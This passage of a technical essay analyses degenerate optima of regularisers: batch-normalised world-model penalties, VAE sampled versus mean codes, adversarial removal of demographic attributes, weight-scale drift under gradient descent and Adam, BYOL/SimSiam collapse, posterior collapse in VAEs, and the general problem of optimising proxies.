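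Suppose one unit of the code is 10, 10.1 and 10.2 for three inputs. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, so it gives the same result as for 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean makes up more than 99.99% of the unit's energy but does not affect the normalised output. This is still true if a linear layer comes before the normalisation, because adding c to every code h adds Wc to every weighted input Wh, and subtracting the batch mean removes Wc.

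Shifting all the codes by the same amount does not change the projector's output, so the gradients of any loss computed from that output with respect to the individual codes sum to zero. The encoder's last layer adds the same bias to every code, so the gradient for this bias is this sum, which is zero. Neither the penalty nor the prediction loss can therefore adjust the bias to remove the component the codes share. In the trained networks, about 10⁻¹⁰ of the penalty's gradient energy and about 10⁻⁹ of the prediction loss's lay along the shared direction.

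At initialisation, differences between inputs made up about 0.01% of the encoder's energy. After one epoch with a penalty, their share was only 3–5% in the encoder, compared with 30–42% at the projector's output. A large constant would be harmless by itself, since a later layer can subtract it. The encoder's effective rank was only 15 to 17, which is stronger evidence of a fault because effective rank ignores the constant. The projector cannot restore differences that the encoder has erased, although it can amplify those that remain.

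The table gives results for LeWorldModel, trained on all four tasks together with ten random seeds. The penalty is SIGReg, and the "encoder term" is an additional penalty on the encoder's own code. Fused and explicit attention are two implementations of the same formula for combining parts of an image in the encoder, and they differ only in their rounding errors. All columns except the last describe the network after one epoch. A run counts as collapsed if the encoder's share is below 5% after two epochs.

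| Training | Share, encoder | Share, projector | Rank, encoder | Rank, projector | Control success | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, fused | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4 | 65.3 | 24.1% | 10 of 10 |
| SIGReg, explicit | 3.9% | 34.3% | 17.3 | 21.4 | 32.0% | 0 of 10 |
| SIGReg, fused | 3.3% | 35.5% | 14.5 | 18.5 | 31.9% | 5 of 10 |
| SIGReg and encoder term, fused | 98.6% | 99.0% | 52.7 | 53.3 | 65.0% | 0 of 10 |

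The encoder term reduced collapsed runs from 50% to 0%. Even the five SIGReg runs that escaped collapse with fused attention were unhealthy, with shares between 9% and 29% after two epochs. With the encoder term, the shares in all ten runs were about 99%. The term gave the bias of the encoder's last layer a gradient, and the bias grew until it cancelled most of the shared part.

The encoder term directly rewards a high share, so control success is the better check. Adding the term doubled control success in LeWorldModel, where an untrained encoder reached 21.5%, and raised it from 45.8% to 95.4% in INTACT. Part of this advantage is faster training. With explicit attention and no encoder term, INTACT reached 91.6% after ten epochs, compared with 97.2% after five epochs with the term.

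In the SIGReg rows, the penalty was only partly satisfied at the projector, where the effective rank was about 20. The two places do differ, but only in degree. The high ranks in the first row measure only rounding noise, because those encoders gave almost the same code for every input.

### A score that rescaling cannot raise

A penalty on the encoder could itself have been open to rescaling. Sun and colleagues call their method SADL (Supply And Demand Loss). Its main score for a batch of N codes with d units is

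F = log det(I + γΣ/e) / (m log(1 + γd/m))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, e is the average squared activation including the shared part, m is the smaller of d and N − 1, and γ is 9. Multiplying every code by s multiplies both Σ and e by s², so F does not change.

For two units and a large batch, F is 1 if the codes have mean zero and vary equally in both directions. If a shared component takes up 96% of the energy, F falls to 0.13. If there is no shared component but all the variation lies along one line, F is 0.64. Dividing by the variance instead of e would also have removed the effect of scale, but the score would then not have depended on the shared component.

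A second score measures how strongly the encoder's variation correlates with the projector's output. To keep the calculation stable, the method adds a small multiple ρ of the average variance to the covariance matrix. For one unit with variance v, the score depends on v/(v + ρv), which is the same for every v. If the program treats the added ρv as a constant r when it computes gradients, the score's value is still correct, but its gradient is that of v/(v + r), a function that increases with v. Training would then enlarge the codes for no benefit. An earlier version of the code contained this error. Correcting it did not change the main results, because only the lower of the two scores affects the loss, and the second score was never the lower one in those runs.

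The encoder term compares the lower score, k, with a target q that reflects how spread out the projector's output is and how well it satisfies the original penalty. The term is roughly [log(q/k)]² when k is below q, and zero otherwise. No gradient passes through q, so the optimiser cannot reduce the encoder term by lowering the target.

Much of the benefit seems to come from where the penalty is applied rather than from this formula. VCReg, a simpler variance and covariance penalty on the encoder, also kept all 15 INTACT runs healthy across five weights. Its best average success was close to SADL's (94.8% versus 95.4%), but its worst single run was lower (87.4% versus 91.2%).

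### Sampled codes and mean codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to its code during training. For each input, the encoder computes a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for every unit, and the decoder receives the sample

z_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i

where ε_i is standard Gaussian noise. A penalty pulls the distribution of z for each input towards a standard Gaussian. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means as the code.

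Many VAE methods aim for a disentangled code, in which each unit follows one factor behind the data, such as an object's position or colour. Some of them penalise the total correlation of the samples, which is zero when the units are independent. For Gaussian codes with covariance matrix C, it equals

½ (Σ_i log C_ii − log det C)

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested whether penalties that encourage independence between the dimensions of a VAE's sampled representation also make the dimensions of its mean representation independent. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven image datasets, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. As the penalty grew stronger, total correlation generally fell in the samples but rose in the means. The extended version, *A Sober Look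 at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), makes the weaker claim that total correlation in the means does not necessarily fall.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, explain the gap with a two-unit example. The second unit's mean is always a tenth of the first's, so the means are completely dependent. The first two rows of the table show their example, and the third shows the effect of less noise.

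| Codes | Variance, unit 1 | Variance, unit 2 | Covariance | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | infinite |
| Samples, noise variances 0.01 and 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Samples, noise variances 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

In the second row, noise swamps the small copy in the second unit, and the penalty is almost zero. Cheng and colleagues proved that if the noise stays between fixed limits, the total correlation of the samples is bounded no matter how dependent Gaussian means become. They therefore added a penalty on the noise variance, which makes the samples resemble the means. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the gap in total correlation between samples and means almost disappeared, and the means became much less dependent.

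Later work traces the fault to units that the decoder hardly uses. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) examined VAEs in which some units had collapsed, meaning that their means hardly varied and their noise had a standard deviation near 1, like the second unit in the example. The average absolute correlation between the means of two units was 0.03 to 0.04 when both were active and 0.17 to 0.23 when at least one had collapsed.

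The fault is therefore less serious for someone who discards the collapsed units. But rescaling every unit to the same variance, a common step before training a classifier, restores the collapsed units to full size. On smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, a classifier using only the active units of one type of VAE identified the category in 54.1% of cases. Adding the rescaled collapsed units raised this to 60.5%, while adding random noise instead gave 53.4%. In the sampled codes, the collapsed units predicted the category no better than chance. Information that sampling noise hides during training can thus be available afterwards, which matters most when the penalty was meant to remove it.

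### Adversarial removal of an attribute

An employer might want a text classifier whose decisions do not depend on the author's race, gender or age. Leaving these attributes out of the input is not enough, because the author's language can reveal them. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, that predicts the attribute from the code. The adversary minimises its own loss A, while the encoder minimises T − λA, so the encoder's loss is lower when the adversary fails.

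In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder on Twitter messages alongside an adversary that predicted a demographic attribute, such as race, from the encoder's output. The main task was to predict a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The race labels came from an earlier project, which had inferred them from location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing any attribute would be right half the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same messages.

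For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy after 50 epochs was 49.0%, which suggests complete success, but the attacker's was 56.0%. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every setting. The last column gives the share of the attacker's advantage over guessing that adversarial training removed.

| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Advantage removed |
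|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

An adversary can fail while the code still contains the attribute. Suppose, as an extreme example, one unit is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the encoder flips the sign each time the adversary has learned it. The adversary is right half the time on average, but a classifier trained on the frozen code is always right. Elazar and Goldberg did not test whether their encoders changed in this way.

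The attacker's result shows that the adversary could have done better, since both had the same architecture. Training had not reached an equilibrium between the encoder and the adversary, so this is a training failure rather than a degenerate optimum in the strict sense. A weaker adversary could produce a true degenerate optimum. For example, if the attribute is the sign of the product of two balanced units, even the best linear adversary may do no better than guess, while a nonlinear attacker recovers the attribute perfectly.

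*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, questions how much Elazar and Goldberg's attackers had learned about the attributes in general. It repeated the experiments on mention detection and found that the attacker generalised poorly to new messages from the same source and to other kinds of text, so the attacker had relied on correlations peculiar to the original sample. An attacker trained on a network without an adversary also failed to generalise. The gender and age data came from only 436 users, so the attackers may have learned the habits of individual authors. For sentiment and race, however, Elazar and Goldberg had reported that the attacker scored 59.7% on 166,000 unseen messages. The criticism weakens the claim that these codes reveal an author's gender or age in general, but the adversary's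 score was still misleading about the data it was trained on.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same gap in networks that predict age. The adversary's predictions became less accurate during training, but logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, still recovered much of the unwanted information afterwards. The paper names limited adversary capacity as one possible cause. Another is that an attribute may correlate with age, in which case removing it completely would make the age predictions worse.

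### Measuring in more places

Each of the three penalties fails because something prevents it from measuring the fault. Batch normalisation subtracts the shared component, noise masks small copies, and a single adversary tests only for what it can currently detect. Penalising the code itself or adding more tests helps, but each new penalty still covers only some faults.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With two it rose to 57.4%, and with ten the network could no longer learn the main task. No setting removed the attributes completely. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data. But the failure of one attacker is not sufficient evidence that a code is safe, as *Privacy-preserving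 Neural Representations of Text* (2018) points out.

The disentanglement method DIP-VAE-I penalises the covariances of the means. Locatello and colleagues found that its means had a consistently low total correlation, but they calculated this by fitting a Gaussian, which gives zero for any uncorrelated codes. Cheng and colleagues found two DIP-VAE-I units that both represented wall colour and were almost uncorrelated but clearly dependent, much like the sine and cosine of one angle.

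Even independent means are not enough. In Cheng and colleagues' own model, two almost independent units both encoded an object's colour, each covering part of the range. Locatello and colleagues prove that this kind of problem cannot be solved in general without further assumptions about the data and the model. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many transformations mix all of them while leaving their joint distribution unchanged, as a rotation does for an isotropic Gaussian.

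Penalties applied in two places can also interfere with each other. In a test with one random seed, Sun and colleagues combined SIGReg at the projector with a fixed penalty on encoder codes that varied too little or mainly in one direction. They measured the effective ranks on one task with fused attention.

| Penalty | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg at the projector | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Fixed penalty on the encoder | 27.9 | 9.7 |
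| Both | 2.1 | 6.1 |

SADL avoided this interference in the main experiments, but it still needed the penalty at the projector. When Sun and colleagues kept only the encoder term, INTACT's success fell from 95.6% to 45.7%.

Adding the encoder term late was less reliable than using it from the start. Sun and colleagues resumed training from seven nearly collapsed networks, with and without the term at its usual weight. With the term, success was 11 to 49 percentage points higher in four cases, 1.6 points higher in one, and about two points lower in two. A larger weight sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. If an encoder gives every input exactly the same code, the term has no gradient, although its value still shows that something is wrong.

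## Whether training reaches the degenerate optimum

A proof that a degenerate optimum exists does not show that gradient descent reaches it. For example, an autoencoder could give each training example a number as its code and learn a decoder that maps every number back to the right example, but *Autoencoders* states that this does not happen in practice.

A likely reason training doesn't reach the degenerate optimum is that the decoder would have to be very steep. If 60,000 images have codes evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and images with neighbouring codes are a distance of 10 apart, the decoder's output must change 600,000 times as fast as its input. Training starts from a much smoother decoder, and a smooth decoder reconstructs best when similar images have similar codes.

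### Scale without a penalty

For the shrinking code, one can calculate the path. Take again the autoencoder with encoder weight u, decoder weight w and T = (1 − uw)², and let r = 1 − uw be the error. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

du/dt = 2rw and dw/dt = 2ru

Both u² and w² then change at the rate 4ruw, so u² − w² stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove more generally, in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, that gradient flow preserves the differences between the squared norms of the layers in networks with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU units.

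If u starts at 0.1 and w at 0.2, the difference is −0.03 throughout, and training ends at u = 0.993 and w = 1.008. Small starting weights therefore end up almost balanced. If w starts at 5 instead, training ends at u = 0.20 and w = 5.00. In both cases the starting weights determine the scale of the code, and nothing pushes it towards zero.

### The drift that a penalty causes

An L1 penalty on the code adds λu to the loss when u is positive. This subtracts λ from du/dt and leaves dw/dt as it was, so

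d(u² − w²)/dt = −2λu

The task loss meanwhile keeps uw close to 1, so the decoder weight grows as the code shrinks. Setting w = 1/u and integrating from u = 1 gives the time the code takes to shrink to size u:

t ≈ (1/(3u³) − u + 2/3)/λ

With λ = 0.1, the code shrinks to half its original size after a time of about 28, to a tenth after 3,300 and to a hundredth after 3.3 million. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 needs 100 steps per unit of time, so a tenfold reduction takes about 330,000 steps. The loss decreases all the way to the degenerate limit, but the code shrinks so slowly that training may stop after a modest reduction. A larger λ shortens the time in proportion but does not change the limit. The contractive penalty λu² is slower still because its gradient approaches zero as the code shrinks. With this penalty, a tenfold reduction takes a time of about 12,500.

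A squared penalty on both weights has the opposite effect and makes the difference u² − w² decay exponentially to zero. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin and colleagues tested the corresponding formula for whole channels on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier. They trained it for 100 epochs and tracked the difference between the squared norms of channels in two neighbouring layers. The measured curves closely matched the predicted ones, and with strong weight decay the difference went to zero. This is good evidence that the conservation law and its corrections describe networks of realistic size, although the experiment had no penalty on activations.

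### Finite steps and adaptive optimisers

With steps of ordinary size, the difference changes even without a penalty. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns u into u + 2ηrw and w into w + 2ηru. Squaring and subtracting shows that the step multiplies u² − w² by

1 − 4η²r²

For η = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the difference shrinks by 1%, and it stops changing once the reconstruction is perfect. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves that the conservation laws hold approximately under SGD, with an error that scales with the square of the step size.

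Finite steps do not always balance the layers. Kunin and colleagues show that the layer with the larger gradients grows relative to the other. In the example, that is the layer with the smaller weight, so the layers become more balanced. In the linear autoencoders with a narrow code, where SGD slowly enlarged the decoder, the error left at the best reconstruction is perpendicular to every output the decoder can produce. The encoder's gradient is therefore zero for every training example while the decoder's is not, so only the decoder grows.

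Large steps also limit how far the code can shrink. At a perfect fit the largest curvature of T is 2(u² + w²), and gradient descent is stable only while this is at most 2/η. With η = 0.01, the decoder weight cannot settle above 10, nor the code below 0.1. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) study what happens at this limit in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*. The weights oscillate, which reduces the imbalance between u and w. When the oscillation dies out, the imbalance stops changing, usually at a nonzero value. Their model has no penalty. With a penalty, the drift and the oscillation should roughly cancel and hold the code near 0.1 while the learning rate stays at 0.01. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0001 would permit a code of 0.01, but each unit of time would take 100 times as many steps.

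Adam changes how fast the code shrinks. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves at the same speed. For two scalars it conserves |u| − |w| instead of u² − w², and for larger two-layer linear networks they found no conserved quantity. With the L1 penalty added to this version, in the limit of small steps, the error settles at a small positive value, so the sign of the decoder's gradient never changes and w grows at a constant rate. The code then shrinks to a tenth of its size after a time of 9 and a hundredth after 99, compared with 3,300 and 3.3 million for gradient flow. Adam itself averages gradients over many steps, so these times are only a guide, but they suggest that an unprotected L1 penalty is more dangerous with Adam than with SGD.

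Two papers describe the same sensitivity in other terms. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that a shared learning rate moves large and small weights by the same amount, so Adam trains two rescaled copies of a network differently even though they compute the same function. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that the balance between two layers can drift whenever weights have individual step sizes. In its experiments, the optimisers Muon and Shampoo built up a large imbalance from tiny initial weights, although Muon still recovered the target matrix almost exactly.

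### BYOL and SimSiam

In joint-embedding training, a constant code is an optimum of the task loss itself. Two methods have no term to exclude it, yet usually avoid it. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced the first in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, or BYOL. An online network encodes one view of an image, and a small extra network, the predictor, uses the result to predict the code that a target network gives the other view. Training adjusts the online network and its predictor by gradient descent. The target network receives no gradient. Its weights ξ follow the online weights θ as a moving average:

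ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

with τ close to 1. The loss is 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the prediction and the target code, so a constant code would bring it to zero. BYOL reached 74.3% on ImageNet with a linear classifier on its codes.

Chen and He (2020) simplified the method in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. Their SimSiam uses the same encoder for both views and treats the target code as a constant when computing gradients, which they call stop-gradient. The table shows what happened when the BYOL and SimSiam teams removed parts of their methods. Random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. The BYOL runs lasted 300 epochs and the SimSiam runs 100.

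| Method | Change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | None | 72.5% |
| BYOL | Target copies the online network at every step | 0.3% |
| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2% |
| BYOL | Target stays at its random starting weights | 18.8% |
| SimSiam | None | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Predictor stays at its random starting weights | 1.5% |

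Low accuracy alone does not prove collapse. With the fixed random predictor, SimSiam's loss stayed high, so training had failed in another way. Removing stop-gradient, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, including batch normalisation, made the loss quickly fall to its minimum, and the codes stopped varying between images. The collapsed optimum therefore exists, and ordinary gradient descent reaches it.

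SimSiam's loss shows why it needs a predictor. The loss averages two terms, each with a different view as the target. Without a predictor, the terms differ only in which view is the target, and the gradient with stop-gradient is half the gradient without it, so stop-gradient changes the speed of training but not its direction.

Neither SimSiam nor the method in the second row of the table has a moving average, yet only SimSiam succeeds. How fast the predictor learns explains at least part of the difference. Grill and colleagues removed the moving average and still reached 66.5% accuracy by raising the predictor's learning rate. When they also raised the learning rate of the layers before the predictor, accuracy fell to about 25%.

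### Why stop-gradient changes the destination

Grill and colleagues note that BYOL does not update its target weights by gradient descent on its loss, and they conjecture that the whole procedure does not minimise any single loss. If so, we cannot infer where training ends from where the loss has its minimum. A constant code is still an equilibrium, because the procedure leaves it unchanged, but whether training reaches it depends on whether nearby codes move towards it or away from it.

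Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) answered this for linear networks in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. In the simplest case, the data are numbers with variance 1, and each view adds independent noise of variance n. The encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the code by p. The loss is

½w²[(1 − p)² + n(1 + p²)]

Without stop-gradient, any encoder lowers this by shrinking w. For n = 1 and p = 0.3, w shrinks at the rate 1.58w. With stop-gradient, only the predicted side responds, and w changes at the rate

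pw[1 − (1 + n)p]

which for the same numbers is +0.12w. The code therefore grows until p reaches 1/(1 + n), or 0.5. If w² starts at 0.01, it ends at 0.17, and the loss rises from 0.008 to 0.13. Training moves away from the minimum of the loss it reports.

The method has its own conservation law, which is that s − p²/a stays constant, where s = w² is the variance of the code and a is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. The encoder and predictor therefore grow or shrink together. Suppose p starts at 1, above its final value of 0.5, and s starts at 0.5. With a = 1, s falls to zero when p is still 0.71, and the code collapses. With a = 4, p reaches 0.5 while s is still 0.31. A fast predictor thus prevents collapse, as in Grill and colleagues' experiment. But an extremely fast one would adapt before the encoder had changed much, so a code that started with low variance would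 still have low variance after training.

Weight decay makes the initial value of s − p²/a fade, which ties the encoder to the predictor, but it also makes the collapsed state attract nearby codes. For n = 1 and a weight decay of 0.01, a code whose predictor starts below about 0.01 collapses once s and p²/a are equal. That threshold rises to 0.14 with a weight decay of 0.1, and when weight decay exceeds 0.125, every start leads to collapse. In practice, a small amount helped. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, BYOL with a linear predictor reached 74.5% accuracy with weight decay and 70.6% without. Because there is a threshold, random starting weights can also determine whether a code collapses, and some of the world models trained with SIGReg did collapse on only half of their seeds.

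Tian and colleagues used the theory to design a method that sets the predictor directly from the correlation matrix of the codes instead of training it. On ImageNet this reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual nonlinear one. However, their theoretical model has zero-mean data and no biases, so it can collapse completely only if the code shrinks to zero. BYOL and SimSiam divide each code by its length, so they can instead collapse to a constant code of unit length.

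*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) addresses that case. It isolates the part of the gradient that moves all codes together, and argues that in SimSiam this shared part pushes the codes away from their common centre. In a mirrored variant of the method, it pushes them towards the centre, and that variant collapses. *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) gives some evidence that the collapsed state repels codes in BYOL itself. When the predictor started as the identity, which allows an obvious collapse, the loss fell almost to zero and the codes bunched together for 10 to 20 epochs. Training then left the collapse without intervention.

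### Drive and decay

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to joint-embedding predictive architectures in *Drive vs. Decay*. They ask whether very small codes grow or shrink. Near zero, the prediction target pulls each direction of the code outwards with a strength they call the drive, and the predictor's own output pulls it back with a strength they call the decay. With the predictor held fixed, the growth rate ρ of a direction satisfies

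ρ² + (β + d)ρ + βd(1 − μ) = 0

where d is the decay, μ is the drive divided by the decay, and β is the speed at which the target network follows the encoder. If μ is above 1, one solution is positive and the direction grows. If μ is below 1, it shrinks. In the example with one weight per layer, μ is 1/((1 + n)p), so the condition μ > 1 is the same as Tian and colleagues' condition for growth.

With d = 1 and μ = 2, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.084 for β = 0.1 and 0.0098 for β = 0.01. With μ = 0.5, the rates are −0.048 and −0.0050. A slower moving-average target therefore delays both learning and collapse but does not determine which occurs. This agrees with SimSiam, but BYOL's collapse without a moving average shows that the target's speed can still matter while the predictor is learning.

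Multiplying the predictor's weights by a constant divides μ by that constant, because the drive is proportional to the predictor and the decay is proportional to its square. De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this in more than 800 settings of a linear encoder on three tabular datasets. The results that follow are averages over the settings that hid the least of the input, with accuracy rescaled within each dataset.

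| Predictor's initial scale | Final loss | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.098 | 16.3 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 0.069 | 14.3 | 0.79 |
| High | 0.031 | 5.9 | 0.59 |

The settings with the lowest loss had the worst codes. Across runs, the number of directions with μ above 1 at the start correlated with the final effective rank, with a correlation of 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third.

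The threshold is less sharp in nonlinear networks. In one group of transformer runs, three quarters of the directions started with μ below about 0.55, but the codes still reached an effective rank of 17. A few directions with μ above 1 may have been enough to produce this rank, or the linear approximation may not hold. The analysis is also local, so it predicts which directions leave zero but not what they will represent.

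In the linear model, weight decay raises the threshold that μ has to exceed, while two anti-collapse penalties, SIGReg and VICReg's variance term, lower it. Such a penalty can therefore help even when its weight is too small to stop the constant code from being the global minimum.

De Melo Costa and colleagues used the theory to design a predictor that starts close to the identity, so that its initial scale cannot overwhelm the drive. In short ImageNet runs with five seeds each, accuracy rose from 25.2% with the standard predictor to 31.7% with the new one. Adding SIGReg gave 29.2% with the standard predictor and 32.2% with the new one. The codes collapsed when the new predictor was frozen at its starting weights, so on images the predictor had to learn as well as start near the identity.

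### Posterior collapse

A variational autoencoder can collapse although it has a decoder and a reconstruction term. The model assumes that each input x comes from a hidden code z with a standard Gaussian distribution p(z), the prior. The decoder defines the probability p(x|z), and the encoder proposes a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that could have produced x. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

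E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and is zero only if the two are identical. For one unit with mean m and standard deviation σ it equals

½(m² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A unit with m = 1 and σ = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.82. If the encoder gives m = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty is zero and z contains no information about x. Researchers call this posterior collapse when it affects the whole code.

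If the code carries no information, an ordinary decoder reconstructs badly, but an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each word from the words before it, may hardly need the code. As an extreme example, suppose the data consist of two sentences that occur equally often. A decoder without a code can give each a probability of one half, so the ELBO is log ½, or −0.69. A code that identifies the sentence raises the reconstruction term to zero, but the KL penalty is then at least 0.69. With a Gaussian encoder the penalty is higher, because reaching 0.69 would require the codes for each sentence to fill exactly half of the prior, which a Gaussian cannot do. The collapsed solution is therefore the global optimum.

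### A lagging encoder

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) argue in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* that training often collapses even when a better solution exists. They rewrite the ELBO as

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution of codes that the decoder itself implies for x. In this form, the encoder's only task is to match the true posterior, but the decoder can also increase the ELBO by moving the true posterior towards the encoder's distribution. At the start, neither distribution depends on the input. If the decoder begins to use the code before the encoder has learned to supply it, the KL term pulls the decoder back.

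To test this, He and colleagues trained a model with a one-dimensional code on artificial sequences and plotted the means of the true posterior and the encoder's distribution for 500 inputs. All the means began at zero. The true posterior's means then spread out and later returned to zero, while the encoder's stayed near zero. Next, they changed only the training procedure. Before each decoder update, they trained the encoder until it stopped improving, and they returned to normal training once the code's information about the input stopped rising, usually within five epochs. With this change, the two distributions agreed and the code stayed in use.

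The model and the objective were the same in both runs, so the path of training must have caused the collapse in this case. The new procedure also gave held-out data a higher likelihood than autoregressive models without a code, on two collections of reviews and questions and one set of handwritten characters. However, it requires extra encoder training. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) describes this training as too slow and applies batch normalisation in the encoder instead.

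### Collapse at the best likelihood

Lucas and colleagues argued in 2019 that collapse can be an optimum of the likelihood log p(x) itself, in which case a better encoder would not prevent it. For example, suppose a linear decoder produces x = wz plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance γ, and the data have mean zero and variance v. The model's variance is w² + γ, and the likelihood is highest when this equals v, so w² = v − γ. If γ is larger than v, no w satisfies this, and the likelihood is highest at w = 0.

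With the best w, the average KL penalty is ½ log(v/γ) when v is above γ and zero otherwise. The table shows this for data with three independent directions, each with its own code unit.

| Variance of the direction | KL, γ = 0.5 | KL, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The true posterior is Gaussian here, so a linear encoder can match it exactly and the lag does not cause the collapse. Raising the assumed noise from 0.5 to 2 makes one more unit collapse, because the model now treats variation in that direction as noise. The remedy is to assume less noise or learn its level. Lowering the KL weight has a similar effect.

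The linear model shows that the explanation from He and colleagues cannot cover every case. It may still hold for their text models, because the decoders in those models can explain most of the data from the preceding words, and their remedy worked without changing the objective.

Wang and colleagues traced collapse in 2021 to non-identifiability, which here means that different values of z give the observed data the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the true posterior is

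p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z)/p(x)

and this equals the prior for every z exactly when p(x|z) does not depend on z. Exact collapse is therefore a property of the fitted decoder and the data, whatever the encoder or the training procedure. It follows that a decoder which must give different codes different distributions cannot collapse completely.

The equivalence is exact, but it does not cover decoders that almost ignore z. In the linear model with γ = 0.5 and w = 0.001, for example, different codes produce different distributions, but the posterior's variance is 0.999998 and the code is useless in practice. The equivalence also does not explain why training produces a decoder that ignores z rather than one that uses it. He et al. offer one explanation, and the noise level provides another in the linear model.

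### Degenerate or correct

Whether a collapsed solution is a fault depends on what the designer wants from the model. In the example with two sentences, the collapsed solution assigns the right probability to each, which is enough if the designer only needs those probabilities. If the designer wants a code that distinguishes the sentences, the solution is a degenerate optimum in the strict sense, and the remedy is to change the objective or restrict the decoder.

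Held-out likelihood can help distinguish the cases. If a model that uses its code gives new data a higher likelihood than the collapsed model does, as He and colleagues found, the collapsed model is a poor solution, and a different training procedure may fix it. If the likelihoods are equal, the data give no reason to use the code. If the collapsed model does better, it makes sense to first check the assumed noise level, since the likelihood comparison can be misleading when the model's assumptions are wrong.

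Collapse of single units can even be useful. Lu and colleagues describe it as how a variational autoencoder removes unneeded dimensions. The encoder fills an unneeded unit with noise from the prior, and the decoder gives that unit a weight of zero. The number of remaining units is then an estimate of the data's dimension.

The same mechanism causes errors when different inputs need different numbers of units. In Lu and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, an 8 may need more dimensions than a 1. A unit that helps to draw an 8 would add noise to every 1, so training tends to set its weight to zero, which blocks it for 8s too. To avoid this, they multiply each sampled activation by 1 − σ before it reaches the decoder. A unit with σ = 1 then passes on zero instead of noise, so the decoder can keep a nonzero weight on that unit for the inputs that need it.

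## The general pattern of optimising a proxy

When people or programs optimise a measurable stand-in for a goal, the measure often improves while the goal does not. Degenerate optima of regularisers look like one case of this pattern. The argument for this view has three premises, and each can be false.

### The argument and its premises

1. The penalty is a proxy, so its formula differs from the property that the designer wants.
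2. Some solution lowers the penalty without having the property, at little cost in task loss.
3. Training favours this solution over solutions that have the property.

If all three conditions hold, the penalty falls but the property does not appear. The argument does not depend on what the penalty measures, so it applies equally to exam results or a robot's reward.

A penalty is a proxy only if it measures something other than exactly what the designer wants. Someone who limits the number of active features to save memory wants a low L0, and TopK provides it. For researchers who want interpretable features, L0 is only a proxy. Martin-Linares and Ling point out that only the reconstruction term of the SAE loss relates directly to the language model's behaviour. They also report that larger SAEs reconstruct better, but that their performance on downstream tasks often levels off or declines.

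A solution that lowers the penalty without producing the intended property doesn't reduce the total loss if it adds more to the task loss than it takes off the weighted penalty. Tying the weights of a linear autoencoder has this effect on rescaling. Whether a solution lowers the total also depends on the penalty's weight, λ. One that adds 0.05 to the task loss and takes 2 off the penalty lowers the total at λ = 0.1, where the weighted penalty falls by 0.2, but not at λ = 0.01, where it falls by 0.02. When the weights are untied, rescaling adds nothing to the task loss, so it lowers the total at every positive λ.

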